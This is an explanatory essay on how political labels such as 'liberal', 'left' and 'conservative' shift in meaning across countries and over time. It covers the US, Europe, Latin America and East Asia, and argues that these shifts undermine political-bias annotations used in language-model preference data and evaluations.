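# How the meanings of "liberal", "left" and "conservative" change between countries, and what this does to political-bias labels for language models

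## Ideological labels and the measurements that rely on them

Ideological labels are words such as "liberal", "left" and "conservative" that sum up the politics of a person, party or text, and their meanings vary between countries. Political scientists have used them in surveys for decades because one question about where someone stands between left and right takes a few seconds and substitutes for dozens of questions about policy. Researchers who work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now use the same words to describe the people who rate a model's answers, the texts a model learns from and the answers themselves.

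Suppose a company pays two people, one in Texas and one in Germany, to rate chatbot answers, and both tick "liberal" on a form about their politics. The Texan probably means that she votes for Democrats and wants the government to do more about health care and schools. The German may mean that he wants lower taxes and less regulation, as does the Free Democratic Party (FDP), the party Germans usually mean by "the Liberals". Or he may only mean that he is relaxed about how other people live, since the word can have either meaning in German. The two could easily agree about same-sex marriage, but the Texan might give an answer that recommends a wealth tax 5 out of 5 while the German gives it 2.

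The dataset now holds two rows, "liberal, 5" and "liberal, 2". A later analyst would see two liberals disagreeing and probably treat the difference as noise. Adding a column for country helps only if the analyst knows that "liberal" means different things in the two countries, and it doesn't show which of the two German senses the rater had in mind. A question about party would reveal more. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a mixed pool of this kind, with 563 raters from the United States and 525 from Germany on one scale from liberal to conservative.

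### How a label fails to travel

On taxes, the Texan and the German are an example of inversion, where the same label stands for opposite policies in two countries. "Left" and "right" can invert too. Ibrahim, Omari and Kaufman (2026), in *Multidimensional Political Attitudes and Polarization Across 141 Countries*, combined dozens of surveys and compared people's social attitudes with their self-placement on a left-right scale. In the United States, people who placed themselves further right tended to be more socially conservative (a correlation of +0.51). In Slovakia, people who placed themselves further left tended to be slightly more socially conservative (−0.20). Ibrahim and colleagues trace this to the association between "left" and the former communist regime. But a correlation of −0.20 is weak, and one could equally say that the label has lost most of its social meaning in Slovakia.

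Drift is a change in a label's meaning over time within one country. After Donald Trump became the Republican nominee, American political activists sometimes saw senators with very conservative voting records as less conservative if they did not support him. Loyalty to Trump had become part of what "conservative" meant, so a "conservative" tag from 2010 does not mean quite the same thing as one from 2021.

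With an offset, the label refers to the same direction in both countries, but the "centre" is in a different place. The cleanest evidence comes from asking people in many countries to place the same invented party. In *A Global Scale of Economic Left-Right Party Positions*, de la Cerda, Bakker and colleagues (2025) asked this of specialists on the parties of 48 countries. One invented party favoured "welfare policies within a market economy" and public investment in education and health. North American specialists, particularly those in the United States, placed it considerably further left than specialists elsewhere did. Correcting for such differences had little effect on the overall ranking of real parties (corrected and raw scores correlated at 0.992), but some individual parties moved noticeably, mostly in comparisons between world regions.

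Weak bundling is a separate problem, which can occur even where everyone agrees on what the words mean. Bundling is the degree to which economic and social views go together in a country, so that one word can cover both. They go together strongly in the United States, where Ibrahim and colleagues put the correlation at +0.70, and less strongly in Germany, at +0.44. The median across the 83 countries they could test was −0.015. In Austria the correlation was −0.47, which means that socially conservative Austrians tend to be on the economic left. An American who hears that someone is "on the left" can guess that person's views on both redistribution and gay rights, and will often be right. In the median country, the same guess would be no better than chance for at least one of the two.

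In some places people hardly use the labels "left" and "right". Hanretty (2025), in *How many people, in which countries, can use the left-right scale?*, examined 219 national election studies. On average, 14% of respondents had never heard of left and right or could not place themselves on the scale. Hanretty counted a study as sound if that share was below 30% and the public's ordering of the parties roughly matched the experts' ordering. By these criteria, which Hanretty admits are partly arbitrary, 176 studies passed. Costa Rica in 2018 and several Brazilian elections failed both. South Africans were generally able to answer the question, but they placed the Economic Freedom Fighters, a radical left party, on the right.

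Survey designers have long known about this. One election questionnaire in the catalogue of DataFirst, a South African data archive, has a separate answer code for "Does not use left/right". Pew Research Center (2026) asked people in most countries to place themselves on a scale from "Extreme left" to "Extreme right", but used a different scale in Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand. It then sorted everyone into left, center and right. In a chart of these groups, "left" looks the same for Japan and Sweden, although the answers come from different questions.

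### Where the labels enter AI work

A preference label is a person's judgement of a model's answer, used to train or evaluate the model. Typically a rater sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one, or gives each a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. They then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, has no reward model and instead trains the chatbot to make the chosen answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. Most such pipelines assume that one set of preferences fits everybody, and Ali and colleagues point out that averaging preferences in this way favours the majority.

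A preference label becomes political only when it is paired with a political-leaning annotation, which records the leaning of a rater, a text, a news outlet or a model's answer. Annotations of raters determine how their judgements are grouped. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (2026) used American survey data to select the 500 questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most, then turned each party's pattern of answers into synthetic preference pairs for training. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) used the same survey data, counted people who merely lean towards a party as members of it, and dropped everyone with no lean. Dropping them is tolerable in a two-party country where most people lean towards one of the parties, but in a country like Costa Rica the same rule could exclude a large part of the public.

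Labels from different sources are also grouped together. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026) uses the same three groups, Left, Center and Right, for Americans' self-placement on a seven-point liberal-conservative scale and for German and Swiss parties taken from voting advice applications (questionnaires that match voters to parties). The shared groups are meant to make the data comparable, but a label whose meaning is reversed or shifted between countries would undermine that comparability.

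Annotators must decide what counts as "liberal" before they can tag a sentence. The rubric in *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) defines an economic liberal as someone who favours government intervention, redistribution, regulation and labour protections. Voters for the FDP, Germany's liberal party, would associate these positions with their opponents. *HebID* (2025), a scheme for political texts in Hebrew, ties "liberal" to civil rights, the separation of religion and state, and support for the judicial system. It has a separate label, "rightist", for hawkish security positions and support for right-wing parties. A speech in favour of higher unemployment benefits therefore counts as liberal only under the economic rubric, and a speech defending the supreme court only under HebID. Both schemes at least state their definitions. Ratings of news outlets are coarser,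 because one rating covers the whole outlet and researchers often apply it to every article.

Researchers also apply these labels to models' own answers. In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political orientation tests to 24 chatbots in the winter of 2023–24, including the Political Compass Test, a 62-statement questionnaire with an economic and a social axis. Most of the tests placed most of the chatbots left of centre. The centre is each test's zero point, which its makers chose, and the Nolan Test classified most of the same chatbots as centrist. Rozado defines liberalism as support for individual rights, democratic governance and a mixed economy, and puts government intervention for the sake of equality under progressivism. Three works on language models and political text therefore define "liberal" in three different ways, and only one of those definitions centres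 on a bigger role for the state.

### Measurement invariance

Psychologists and survey researchers have a name for the property that is missing in these cases. Measurement invariance means that an instrument measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. For a question about labels, it requires that a person's answer depend on that person's views and not, in addition, on the country:

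P(answer | views, country) = P(answer | views)

An item shows differential item functioning when people with the same views answer it differently because they belong to different groups.

An invented example shows what this does to a dataset. Countries A and B each have 100 raters, of whom 50 want higher taxes and more public services and 50 want the opposite. All the raters score the same answer, which recommends a wealth tax. Those who want higher taxes give it 5, and the others give it 2. The two populations differ only in how they label themselves. In A, the people who want higher taxes tick "liberal" and the rest tick "conservative", while in B it is the reverse, so the probability that a supporter of higher taxes ticks "liberal" is 1 in A and 0 in B.

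| Average score for the answer | Ticked "liberal" | Ticked "conservative" | All raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Country B | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Both together | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Liberals and conservatives differ by three points within each country but not in the pooled data, so an analyst would conclude that they judge the answer alike. Adding a term for country to a regression does not help, because the two countries have the same average. The analyst would have to let the effect of the label itself differ by country (an interaction term), and few people do that unless they already suspect a problem. Unequal numbers of raters make the result more misleading. If A supplies two thirds of the raters, the pooled gap is one point in A's direction, which looks like a modest effect of politics shared by both countries, although the actual gaps are three points in opposite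 directions.

That example is extreme. Differential item functioning can also be a mere shift along the scale. In an illustration from Lin and Lee (2023), *Anchoring Vignettes as a Diagnostic Tool for Cross-National (in)Comparability of Survey Measures*, the same degree of leftness leads a person in one country to answer 4 and a person in another to answer 2. Lin and Lee separate this shift from two other ways in which left-right answers stop being comparable. People in one country may answer based on party loyalty or social position, while people in another answer based on policy. People who do think of policy may also have different policies in mind. In a survey of nine European countries, Lin and Lee found the shift to be fairly small between the Western European ones. But their questionnaire first told respondents which policies to think about. That was a sensible way to isolate how respondents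 used the numbers, but it makes the result weak evidence about a bare "liberal" or "left" on a rater's sign-up form, where nobody has specified the policies.

Studies that document this problem also rely on measures being comparable across countries. Ibrahim and colleagues' common scale assumes that each survey question relates to the underlying attitude in the same way in every country. When they checked this by fitting the scale separately in five world regions, the questions about social attitudes behaved rather differently from region to region (the median correlation between regional results was 0.28). Small differences between countries on that scale are therefore not very reliable. The difference between +0.51 in the United States and −0.20 in Slovakia is large enough to take seriously, especially because it fits what is known about the word's history under communism.

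### Poor translation and unstable answers

A questionnaire may change meaning in translation, and a model may give different answers when asked the same question twice. Both problems have effects similar to those of the label problem, and discussions of political bias in language models often confuse them with it.

Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether differences in models' scores between languages persist when the translation changes, and whether they exceed the variation between repeated runs. They gave the Political Compass Test to five models in English, Spanish and French, four times in each language, then repeated the Spanish and French rounds with new machine translations. On the economic axis, which runs from −10 to +10, GPT-3.5 scored 4.8 points further right in French than in English,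 while the newer GPT-5.2 scored 1.7 points further left. With the new translations the shifts were 5.6 and 1.6 points, so they do not depend on the official French wording, although the design does not separate the effect of the language from the effect of translating the questions at all. Of the 13 shifts that did not depend on a handful of questions, 12 kept their direction and remained robust under the new translations. The most robust shifts were also more than twice as large as the variation between runs. Wording still affected some individual results, and one shift for Qwen-2.5 changed sign.

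The findings so far do not concern labels. Levy Yeyati and colleagues deliberately gave the models in the main experiment no political identity, because the same label may call up different associations in different languages. Better translation would not have removed that difficulty, since a dictionary will already translate the English "liberal" as the German "liberal". More consistent answers would not remove it either. If a chatbot gave identical answers in every language and on every run, and those answers matched the programme of the invented centre party that de la Cerda and colleagues described, specialists in the United States would still place the chatbot further left than specialists in Europe would.

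## "Liberal" and "conservative" in the United States, Europe and Latin America

"Liberal" can describe someone in the United States who wants the government to do more about health care, or someone in Germany who wants lower taxes. Both uses come from the opponents of absolute monarchy. Before they adopted the word, people used it mainly to praise someone's character. The historian Helena Rosenblatt derives it from the Latin *liberalitas*, the generosity of a free citizen, rather than from *libertas*, freedom. According to Sippel's (2020) review of Rosenblatt's *The Lost History of Liberalism*, a liberal king was one who granted his people freedoms, which he or his successor could take away. "Liberal" came to describe a kind of government only when people claimed those freedoms as natural rights.

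French politicians spoke of "liberal ideas" around the time of Napoleon's coup in 1799. According to Freeden and Fernández-Sebastián in *European Liberal Discourses*, people in Spain and Sweden began to call a person "a liberal" in about 1809–10. From 1812, newspapers in Europe and the Americas increasingly used the word, usually for the Spanish *liberales*, who wanted a constitution. Their enemies probably coined "liberalism". In 1820 a Spanish journalist listed six points on which liberals across Europe agreed: individual freedom, respect for property, free expression, equality before the law, a fair distribution of taxes, and public office open to merit. A voter for Germany's FDP and an American Democrat could both accept that list today, although they would disagree about which distribution of taxes is fair.

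The dispute over the state's role began in Europe. From the 1830s writers also applied "liberal" to economics, and some came to equate it with free trade and laissez-faire. Industrial poverty then posed a problem for liberals. According to Sippel, the German economists Wilhelm Roscher, Bruno Hildebrand and Karl Knies argued that egoism and unlimited competition were not a moral basis for an economy, and British and American academics took up their ideas. The British "new liberals" wanted the state to give people the means to use their freedom. L. T. Hobhouse made their case in *Liberalism* (1911), which had a marked influence in Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain but not in Denmark.

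Free-market economists tend to see this change as a corruption of the word. Klein (2021), in *FDR versus Liberalism*, dates the change in Britain to the years after 1880 and calls the new meaning quite contrary to the old one. Freeden and Fernández-Sebastián instead count the welfare state as a liberal achievement. The two sides disagree about whether a person without money or schooling is free in the sense that liberals care about. The history of the word cannot settle that question, but it does show that both meanings were in use in Europe well before Franklin Roosevelt became US president.

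### How the New Deal fixed the American meaning

Americans rarely used "liberal" and "conservative" for their own party politics before the Great Depression. According to a 2002 opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times, the older pairs were "individualists" against "paternalists" and "radicals" against "progressives". Liberalism became a lasting American political label in the summer of 1932, according to a historical interview on the website Bunk. Roosevelt wanted a name for his programme that would not make him sound like a socialist, a defender of failed capitalism or an authoritarian, and he tried several before settling on "liberal". According to a review of Rosenblatt's book from AIER, a free-market institute, the word was already contested. Both accounts can be right, since writers may have fought over "liberal" for years before it became the usual name for one side in national elections.

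Roosevelt's opponents did not give up the word "liberal" easily. Herbert Hoover, the president he had defeated, used it to mean individual liberty and opposition to bureaucracy. Raymond Moley, a former New Dealer, charged in 1938 that the New Deal was leading away from liberalism, and the Republican candidate Wendell Willkie used the word five times in his 1940 acceptance speech, according to the History News Network. In 1941 Roosevelt gave the definitions that lasted. He said liberals believe the government has a duty to find remedies when new problems are too big for individuals, while conservatives believe individual initiative and private charity will cope in the long run.

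*The Stigmatization of the Liberal Label in Modern American Politics* (Asard, 2009) attributes Roosevelt's success in claiming the word "liberal" largely to the popularity of the programmes he linked to it, such as Social Security and public works. In 1945 Hoover finally accepted "conservative" for himself and his party, adding that American conservatives were akin to the English liberals of the nineteenth century. His views had stayed much the same, but he changed labels because Roosevelt's side had successfully claimed "liberal". *The Politics of Language*, a book by the legal scholar Rotunda (1986), examines "liberal" in the United States as an example of how political words both reflect and shape the way people think.

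American commentators also began to use "left", "right" and "centre" for their own country's politics during the New Deal. The linguist Nunberg (2003) notes in *The Liberal Label* that they had previously kept those words mostly for foreign politics and for factions of radical movements. The American habit of treating "liberal" and "left" as synonyms therefore dates only from the 1930s. Researchers rely on this habit whenever they sort Americans' liberal-conservative answers and German parties into the same left, centre and right groups.

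American liberals later became embarrassed by the word "liberal". John F. Kennedy was happy to call himself a liberal, by which he meant someone who cares about people's health, housing, schools, jobs and civil rights. From the late 1960s, many voters associated the word with riots, crime, rising taxes and protests against the Vietnam War, and Republicans encouraged this association. In 1988 Ronald Reagan mocked it as the dreaded "L-word", and the Democratic candidate, Michael Dukakis, did not admit to being a liberal until a few days before the election. When Hillary Clinton was asked in 2007 whether she was a liberal, she said she preferred "progressive".

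Asard stresses that these politicians kept their liberal views and dropped only the name. Voters were also reluctant to call themselves liberal. In the 2008 exit poll, which covered 17,836 people, 22% called themselves liberal, 34% conservative and 44% moderate. Barack Obama won that election with about 53% of the vote, so less than half of his voters can have called themselves liberal. If a form asks American raters for their ideology, many with liberal policy views will therefore choose the middle option, and how many do so will depend on how respectable the word "liberal" is that year.

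### Liberal parties to the left and right of centre

In much of continental Europe, socialists and social democrats became the main advocates of an active state, which probably gave liberal parties less reason to advocate one. Sweden is a partial exception, because liberals there took up social reform before the Social Democrats had a distinct identity. Liberal parties therefore share a name and an international federation, Liberal International, but disagree about how much the state should do.

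Germany's FDP emphasizes private property and markets. The ordoliberals, a group of economists and lawyers around the University of Freiburg, wanted a strong state that would break up cartels and keep markets competitive, so "limited government" is too simple a description of the German tradition. They wanted the state to set the rules and otherwise not intervene, whereas Roosevelt also wanted it to hire the unemployed.

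The Netherlands has two liberal parties. The VVD (People's Party for Freedom and Democracy) is a classical liberal party that became stricter on immigration as the far right grew. D66 (Democrats 66) is a social-liberal party that strongly supports immigrants. Both belong to Liberal International and recognise each other as liberals, so a Dutch rater who identifies as "liberal" on a survey could vote for either.

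Danish party names are more confusing still. Venstre means "Left", but the party is on the liberal centre-right, as The Economist's *Liberal blues* pointed out during the 2016 American campaign. Venstre began in the nineteenth century as a farmers' party opposed to Højre ("Right"), which represented the great landowners and the king's officials. Danish liberalism kept its rural suspicion of an overbearing state, so when social democrats later built a much bigger state, Venstre ended up on the right even though its views had changed little. Another Danish party, Radikale Venstre ("Radical Left"), is also liberal, and it puts more emphasis on social justice than the FDP does.

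British liberalism moved well to the left of the Danish kind when Hobhouse's generation and the Liberal governments before the First World War laid the foundations of the welfare state. The Liberal Democrats were formed by a merger of the Liberal Party with a breakaway group from Labour, and they have governed in coalition with the Conservatives. An American would call much of their programme liberal, but in Britain they compete with Labour, a larger party to their left.

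The meaning of "Liberal" differs even between countries that share a language, such as Canada and Australia. Canada's Liberals are a party of the centre and centre-left, and their main rivals are the Conservatives. The Liberal Party of Australia, which Robert Menzies founded in 1944, is the country's main centre-right party and has usually governed with the rural Nationals against Labor. Many of its members call themselves conservatives. Australians often say "small-l liberal" when they mean the social attitude rather than the party. A rater in Toronto and a rater in Sydney who both write "I vote Liberal" therefore support opposite sides.

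"Conservative" also differs between countries, mainly in what it implies about the state. In the United States, economic conservatism usually means resistance to federal intervention, whereas European conservatives have long used the state. Otto von Bismarck, who opposed both liberals and socialists, introduced Germany's first welfare-state measures, and Sippel notes that many judged the Conservative Benjamin Disraeli to have done more for ordinary British people than the Liberal William Gladstone. Even in the United States, resistance to intervention had limits in practice. Dwight Eisenhower, the first Republican president after the New Deal, left Social Security in place and warned his more conservative brother that any party that abolished it would disappear from American politics.

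### Latin America: old parties and market reform

Freeden and Fernández-Sebastián note that liberal ideas in parts of Spanish America preceded or paralleled those in Europe, and that political language crossed the Atlantic in both directions. After independence, liberals and conservatives became the two main parties in many of the new republics. Liberals usually wanted a federal state, a church without official privileges, and free trade, which suited the urban commercial middle class. Conservatives drew support from rural landowners and defended the church. A local strongman might adopt either name just to look respectable.

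Several of these parties survived long after the quarrels over the church had faded, and they moved in different directions:

- Colombia's Liberals, who date from 1848, joined the Socialist International in 1999.
- The Somoza family ruled Nicaragua for four decades, until 1979, mostly through a party called the Nationalist Liberal Party. A dissident liberal party, founded in 1944, supported the Marxist revolution that overthrew them.
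- In Honduras the Liberal president Manuel Zelaya became an ally of the Venezuelan socialist Hugo Chávez before he was ousted in 2009.

A newer usage arrived with the market reforms of the late twentieth century. According to The Economist, "liberal", often with the prefix "neo-", is a pejorative in French- and Spanish-speaking countries for a heartless philosophy of small government, and for a world order in which the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank push poor countries into market policies. Americans use "liberal" to mean nearly the opposite. People who use "neoliberal" are usually critics, but "liberal" alone can be either an insult or a proud self-description.

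This second usage, in which "liberal" means "free-market", does not fit most of the region's organised liberal parties well. Liberal International had ten Latin American member parties in 2016, and declarations of principles are available for nine of them. All nine parties support liberal democracy and individual rights. Seven also call for redistribution and wider access to education, while promises of lower taxes or a minimal state are less common.

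Declarations of principles, however, are a weak guide to what politicians and voters think. Surveys of legislators and voters in Paraguay, Honduras and Nicaragua show a less consistent pattern. Honduran Liberal legislators were to the right of their conservative opponents on ownership, scoring 34 points higher on a scale of 0 to 100 in support for private ownership of major companies. The Honduran conservatives favoured state ownership more than Nicaragua's socialist Sandinistas did. In Paraguay, Liberal legislators were to the left of the conservatives on inequality, scoring 18 points higher in support for state action against it.

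Liberal voters in all three countries supported state action against inequality less than their opponents did, so in Paraguay the party's legislators and its voters leaned in opposite directions. The parties' commitment to individual rights also did not reliably extend to same-sex marriage. In Nicaragua, approval of it was 16 points higher among Sandinista voters than among liberal voters. Each group had few legislators, and many of the other differences could be due to chance, so these figures are better evidence that the label is unreliable than of where any one party stands.

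In Brazil, "liberal" usually has its economic meaning. Political scientists call Fernando Collor's market reforms of the early 1990s liberal, and "ultraliberal" is a common name for admirers of the free-market Austrian and Chicago schools of economics. Many Brazilians on the right describe themselves as liberal on the economy and conservative on customs, a combination that would sound contradictory to most Americans. Party names are a poor guide to a politician's views. Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018 as the candidate of the Social Liberal Party, although his politics were not social-liberal in any European sense.

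Javier Milei, who became president of Argentina in December 2023 after campaigning on spending cuts, calls himself a "libertarian liberal". He often defines liberalism as unrestricted respect for other people's life projects, but he opposes legal abortion, which American liberals would regard as a clear breach of that principle. On both taxes and abortion he is closer to an American conservative. This makes Argentina a good test case for persona prompts, which tell a language model to answer as a given kind of person.

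### What Trump did to "conservative"

Differences between countries took generations to develop, but a label's meaning can also change within a few years, as that of "conservative" did under Donald Trump. *Trump and the Shifting Meaning of "Conservative"* (Hopkins and Noel, 2022) reports evidence of this from a survey of political activists, such as local party chairs and people who had run for office. Activists should be especially likely to notice finer distinctions within a party.

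The activists saw the names of two politicians and said which was more liberal or more conservative. Three surveys during the 2016 campaign, each with roughly 1,000 respondents, yielded 9,030 comparisons of senators. A fourth, in April 2021, had 1,110 respondents and covered 114 politicians, including Trump himself. A plain count of how often activists picked a senator as the more conservative would be unfair, because some senators happen to face very moderate opponents. Hopkins and Noel therefore used the Bradley-Terry method, which gives every politician a score and, in its standard form, assumes that

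P(A is judged more conservative than B) = a / (a + b)

where a and b are the scores of the two politicians. If A scores 0.6 and B scores 0.2, activists should pick A three times out of four. The method then finds the set of scores that best fits all the answers at once, much as a sports ranking allows for the strength of each team's opponents.

Hopkins and Noel compared the results with DW-NOMINATE, a standard measure that scores members of Congress from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their votes. In their account for YouGov, the polling company that ran the surveys, they report that Jeff Flake and Ben Sasse voted about as conservatively as Ted Cruz in this period. But activists in 2016 judged Flake and Sasse, who had both spoken out against Trump, significantly more moderate than Cruz. Jeff Sessions and Tom Cotton, who supported Trump, seemed to activists far more conservative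 than their votes. By 2021 activists rated Trump as more conservative than all but 10 of the 114 politicians, although he had promised in 2016 to protect Social Security and had backed higher taxes on the wealthy.

Activists' ratings of Pat Toomey, a senator from Pennsylvania, show the change. He became known as an opponent of taxes and spending, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reports that activists placed him among the 25 most conservative senators in 2016. In early 2021 he voted to convict Trump at his second impeachment trial, and a few months later activists rated him as a fairly liberal Republican. Toomey objected publicly and defended his record. The two ratings are not fully comparable, because in 2016 most Republicans were rated only by Republican activists, while in 2021 activists from both parties rated everyone.

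There are two other reasons for caution. Activists declined to judge 40% of the pairs in 2016 because they did not know one or both senators, and little-known senators tended to come out near the centre. Votes are also an imperfect standard, because senators vote only on what reaches the floor, often out of party loyalty. Activists may know things about a senator's views, on abortion for example, that the voting record does not contain. Neither problem easily explains why the errors should line up with support for Trump. In *Conversations with Authors*, an interview series of the *American Political Science Review*, Noel says he was surprised that activists with little enthusiasm for Trump showed the same pattern.

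Surveys about real senators cannot rule out that some other difference between the senators affects the results. Amira (2022), *Donald Trump's Effect on Who is Considered "Conservative"*, ruled this out with an experiment. Participants read a profile of an invented Republican candidate for the House of Representatives, whose stated positions were always the same. The profile described him as a supporter of Trump, described him as a critic of Trump, or did not mention Trump. Dolan (2022), in *The "Trump effect" has an important impact on the perceived ideology*, gives the figures for the 416 participants. On a seven-point scale from extremely liberal to extremely conservative, the candidate's average rating was 4.85 when the profile did not mention Trump. He was rated 0.77 points more conservative when he supported Trump and 0.38 points less conservative when he criticized Trump.

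The experiment shows that Trump's name causes the shift, but the shift has two possible explanations. Loyalty to Trump may have become part of what "conservative" means, or the word may have kept its policy meaning while readers used the candidate's loyalty to guess positions that the profile left out. Amira found signs of such guessing, since participants thought the pro-Trump candidate was more likely to want money for a border wall, support aggressive policing and believe in election fraud. She does not claim to have separated the two explanations.

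*Has Donald Trump changed the perceived meaning of "conservative"?* (2026), a conference paper with replications and extensions, finds that Trump influences which legislators and policies Americans see as conservative. Its evidence is mixed on whether people's definitions of the word changed after his first term. People may define the word as they did before but apply it to different politicians.

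Under either explanation, annotators can disagree about how to label a text or a person. One who goes by policy would tag a Toomey speech on spending as conservative in 2021, while one who goes by reputation might not.

### Usual economic and social content

Defining these words by policy is still the most practical way to compare countries, although it leaves out loyalty to a leader. The entries below describe typical usage, but some speakers in every country use the words differently.

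| Label | Where | Usual economic content | Usual social content | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | United States | Government intervention to improve society | Gay marriage, abortion rights, gun regulation | Amira |
| Conservative | United States | Little federal intervention, more power for the states | Traditional family, opposition to abortion, gun rights | Amira |
| Liberal | Britain | Welfare state, with some collective alongside private property | Free development of the individual | Freeden and Fernández-Sebastián |
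| Liberal | Germany | Market economy under rules that the state enforces | Rule of law | Freeden and Fernández-Sebastián |
| Liberal | Denmark | Opposition to regulation | Responsibility of citizens | Freeden and Fernández-Sebastián |
| Liberal | French- and Spanish-speaking countries, everyday speech | Small government, market reform | None in particular | The Economist |
| Liberal | Latin American members of Liberal International | Redistribution (seven of nine parties) | Individual rights (all nine) | The parties' declarations of principles |

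## Left, right, liberal and conservative in East Asia

In East Asia, the labels "liberal" and "conservative" are a less reliable guide to a party's view of taxes and the state than in Europe and the Americas, where people who know the country can usually guess something about that view from the label. The main parties of Japan, South Korea and Taiwan divided over security and national identity more than over the economy. In China, where the Communist Party allows no rivals, "left" and "right" describe positions in a debate about how far the country should move away from socialism.

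Translation hides some of these differences. Japanese *hoshu*, Korean *bosu* and Mandarin *baoshou* are readings of the same two Chinese characters, and dictionaries translate each as "conservative". The word describes the right in Japan and South Korea, but in mainland China, people who connect it with either side usually connect it with the left.

| Place | Label | Literal meaning | Usual political meaning |
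|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | *hoshu* | Conservative | For the US alliance and a revised constitution |
| Japan | *kakushin* | Reform, renewal | For the pacifist constitution, against the US alliance |
| Japan | *riberaru* | Loanword from "liberal" | Moderate left |
| South Korea | *bosu* | Conservative | Hard line on North Korea, close US alliance |
| South Korea | *jinbo* | Progress | Engagement with North Korea |
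| China | *zuo* | Left | Socialist orthodoxy, state ownership |
| China | *you* | Right | Markets, political liberalisation |
| Taiwan | Blue | Colour of the Kuomintang | Closer relations with mainland China |
| Taiwan | Green | Colour of the Democratic Progressive Party | A separate Taiwan, in some cases formal independence |

### Japan: conservatives, reformists and "riberaru"

The Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) has been Japan's main conservative party since the Liberals and the Democrats merged to form it in 1955. The "Liberal" in its English name translates *jiyū*, the ordinary Japanese word for freedom. The party governed without a break until 1993, with the Japan Socialist Party and the Japanese Communist Party in opposition.

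According to *Ideological Perception Gap*, an analysis on the website Nippon.com, these two camps fought mainly over the constitution and security, whereas Western parties fought over economic policy. The *hoshu* camp wanted to revise the post-war constitution, which renounces war, and to strengthen the alliance with the United States. Although *kakushin* means "reformist", the *kakushin* camp wanted to keep the constitution as it was and end the security arrangements with the United States.

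After the Cold War, the loanword *riberaru* partly replaced *kakushin*. *Riberaru* became prominent in the 2017 election, when a new party led by the governor of Tokyo turned away opposition politicians who did not accept its positions on security and the constitution. Some of them founded the Constitutional Democratic Party, which Japanese newspapers called *riberaru*. Its leader, Yukio Edano, said he was also a conservative.

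English-language writers have also used "liberal" about Japan in the free-market sense. In RAND's *Paradoxes* (2007), the economist Charles Wolf reported that Japanese supporters of privatising the post office's savings bank counted as liberals and opponents as conservatives. Junichiro Koizumi, an LDP prime minister, led the privatisation effort, and the main opposition party voted against his bill. Anyone who pools English texts about Japan under the tag "liberal" will therefore group Koizumi's supporters with the people who spent the following decade opposing his party.

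### Younger voters who call the Communists conservative

Only about half of Japanese voters still see politics as a contest between *hoshu* and *kakushin*, with the LDP at one end and the Communists at the other. Since the 1980s, political scientists have asked people to place the parties on a scale from 0 (*kakushin*) to 10 (*hoshu*). In a web survey soon after the 2012 general election, people in their sixties gave the LDP an average of 7.8 and the Communists 3.4. People in their fifties put the parties in the same order but somewhat closer to the centre.

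Respondents under 40 put the Communists on the conservative half of the scale. They also rated the Japan Restoration Party (Ishin), which most analysts call right-wing populist, as far more reformist than the Communists. *Ideological Perception Gap* estimates that more than 40% of voters share this view, including many who were in their forties at the time. Researchers at the University of Tsukuba got much the same result in a postal survey. So did the Yomiuri newspaper and Waseda University in 2017, even though their questionnaire used "liberal" instead of *kakushin* ("reformist"), which suggests that a more modern word does not solve the problem.

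*How Does Age Affect Perceptions of Parties' Ideological Locations?* (Endo and Jou, 2014) used surveys covering nearly three decades to examine whether young people were just less attentive and would adopt the usual order as they aged. Older people saw a wider ideological gap between the parties than younger people did, and the link with age grew stronger over time. Endo and Jou attribute most of this to generation. On their account, people who grew up after the Cold War learned a different order and have kept it, so the conventional one should become rarer as older voters die. Their later book on the subject, *Ideorogii to Nihon Seiji* (2019), has a subtitle that refers to a "conservative" and a "progressive" that differ by generation.

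The averages hide disagreement among voters about where the parties stand. A party can average 5 because everyone thinks it is moderate, or because some people put it at 1 and others at 9. The political scientist Gō Murakami looked instead at the order in which each person placed the parties. His *保革イデオロギーの理解の世代差* ("Generational differences in the understanding of conservative-progressive ideology") summarises the results for people born in 1968 or later, based on data from 2017. Between 30% and 40% of them placed Ishin or the LDP as more reformist than the Communists. About 30% kept the historical order, and another 30% or so could not place the Communists relative to the other parties. Younger Japanese voters therefore share no single usage that a researcher could substitute for the old one.

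The University of Tsukuba's *TSUKUBA FRONTIER* suggests that younger Japanese people call the Communist Party conservative because they judge parties by how they behave. On this account, the Communists never change their policies, while Ishin promises to break through political stagnation. This is a reasonable reading of *kakushin*, the Japanese term for the progressive side, which literally means "reform". Japanese politics since the 1990s has also consisted largely of arguments about reforming the electoral system, the bureaucracy and then, under Koizumi, the economy. The electoral system introduced in 1994, with one winner per district, pushed the parties' policies closer together, so voters had less reason to learn the old distinction between conservative and progressive.

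Older and younger voters seem to differ much less in their policy views than in how they label the parties. If so, this is differential item functioning within a single country. A 70-year-old Japanese rater and a 35-year-old one may both tick "reformist" but have different parties in mind. Party placements are only indirect evidence of what people think the words mean. A Japanese choice experiment tests this more directly.

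### South Korea: North Korea and the word "liberal"

South Koreans usually call the two sides of their politics *bosu* (conservative) and *jinbo* (progressive). "Left" is a riskier word. South Korea fought a war against communist North Korea, which still claims its territory, and the National Security Act of 1948 makes it a crime to praise the North. Conservatives have long accused progressives of being *jongbuk*, followers of the North, so few mainstream politicians have wanted to call themselves "left".

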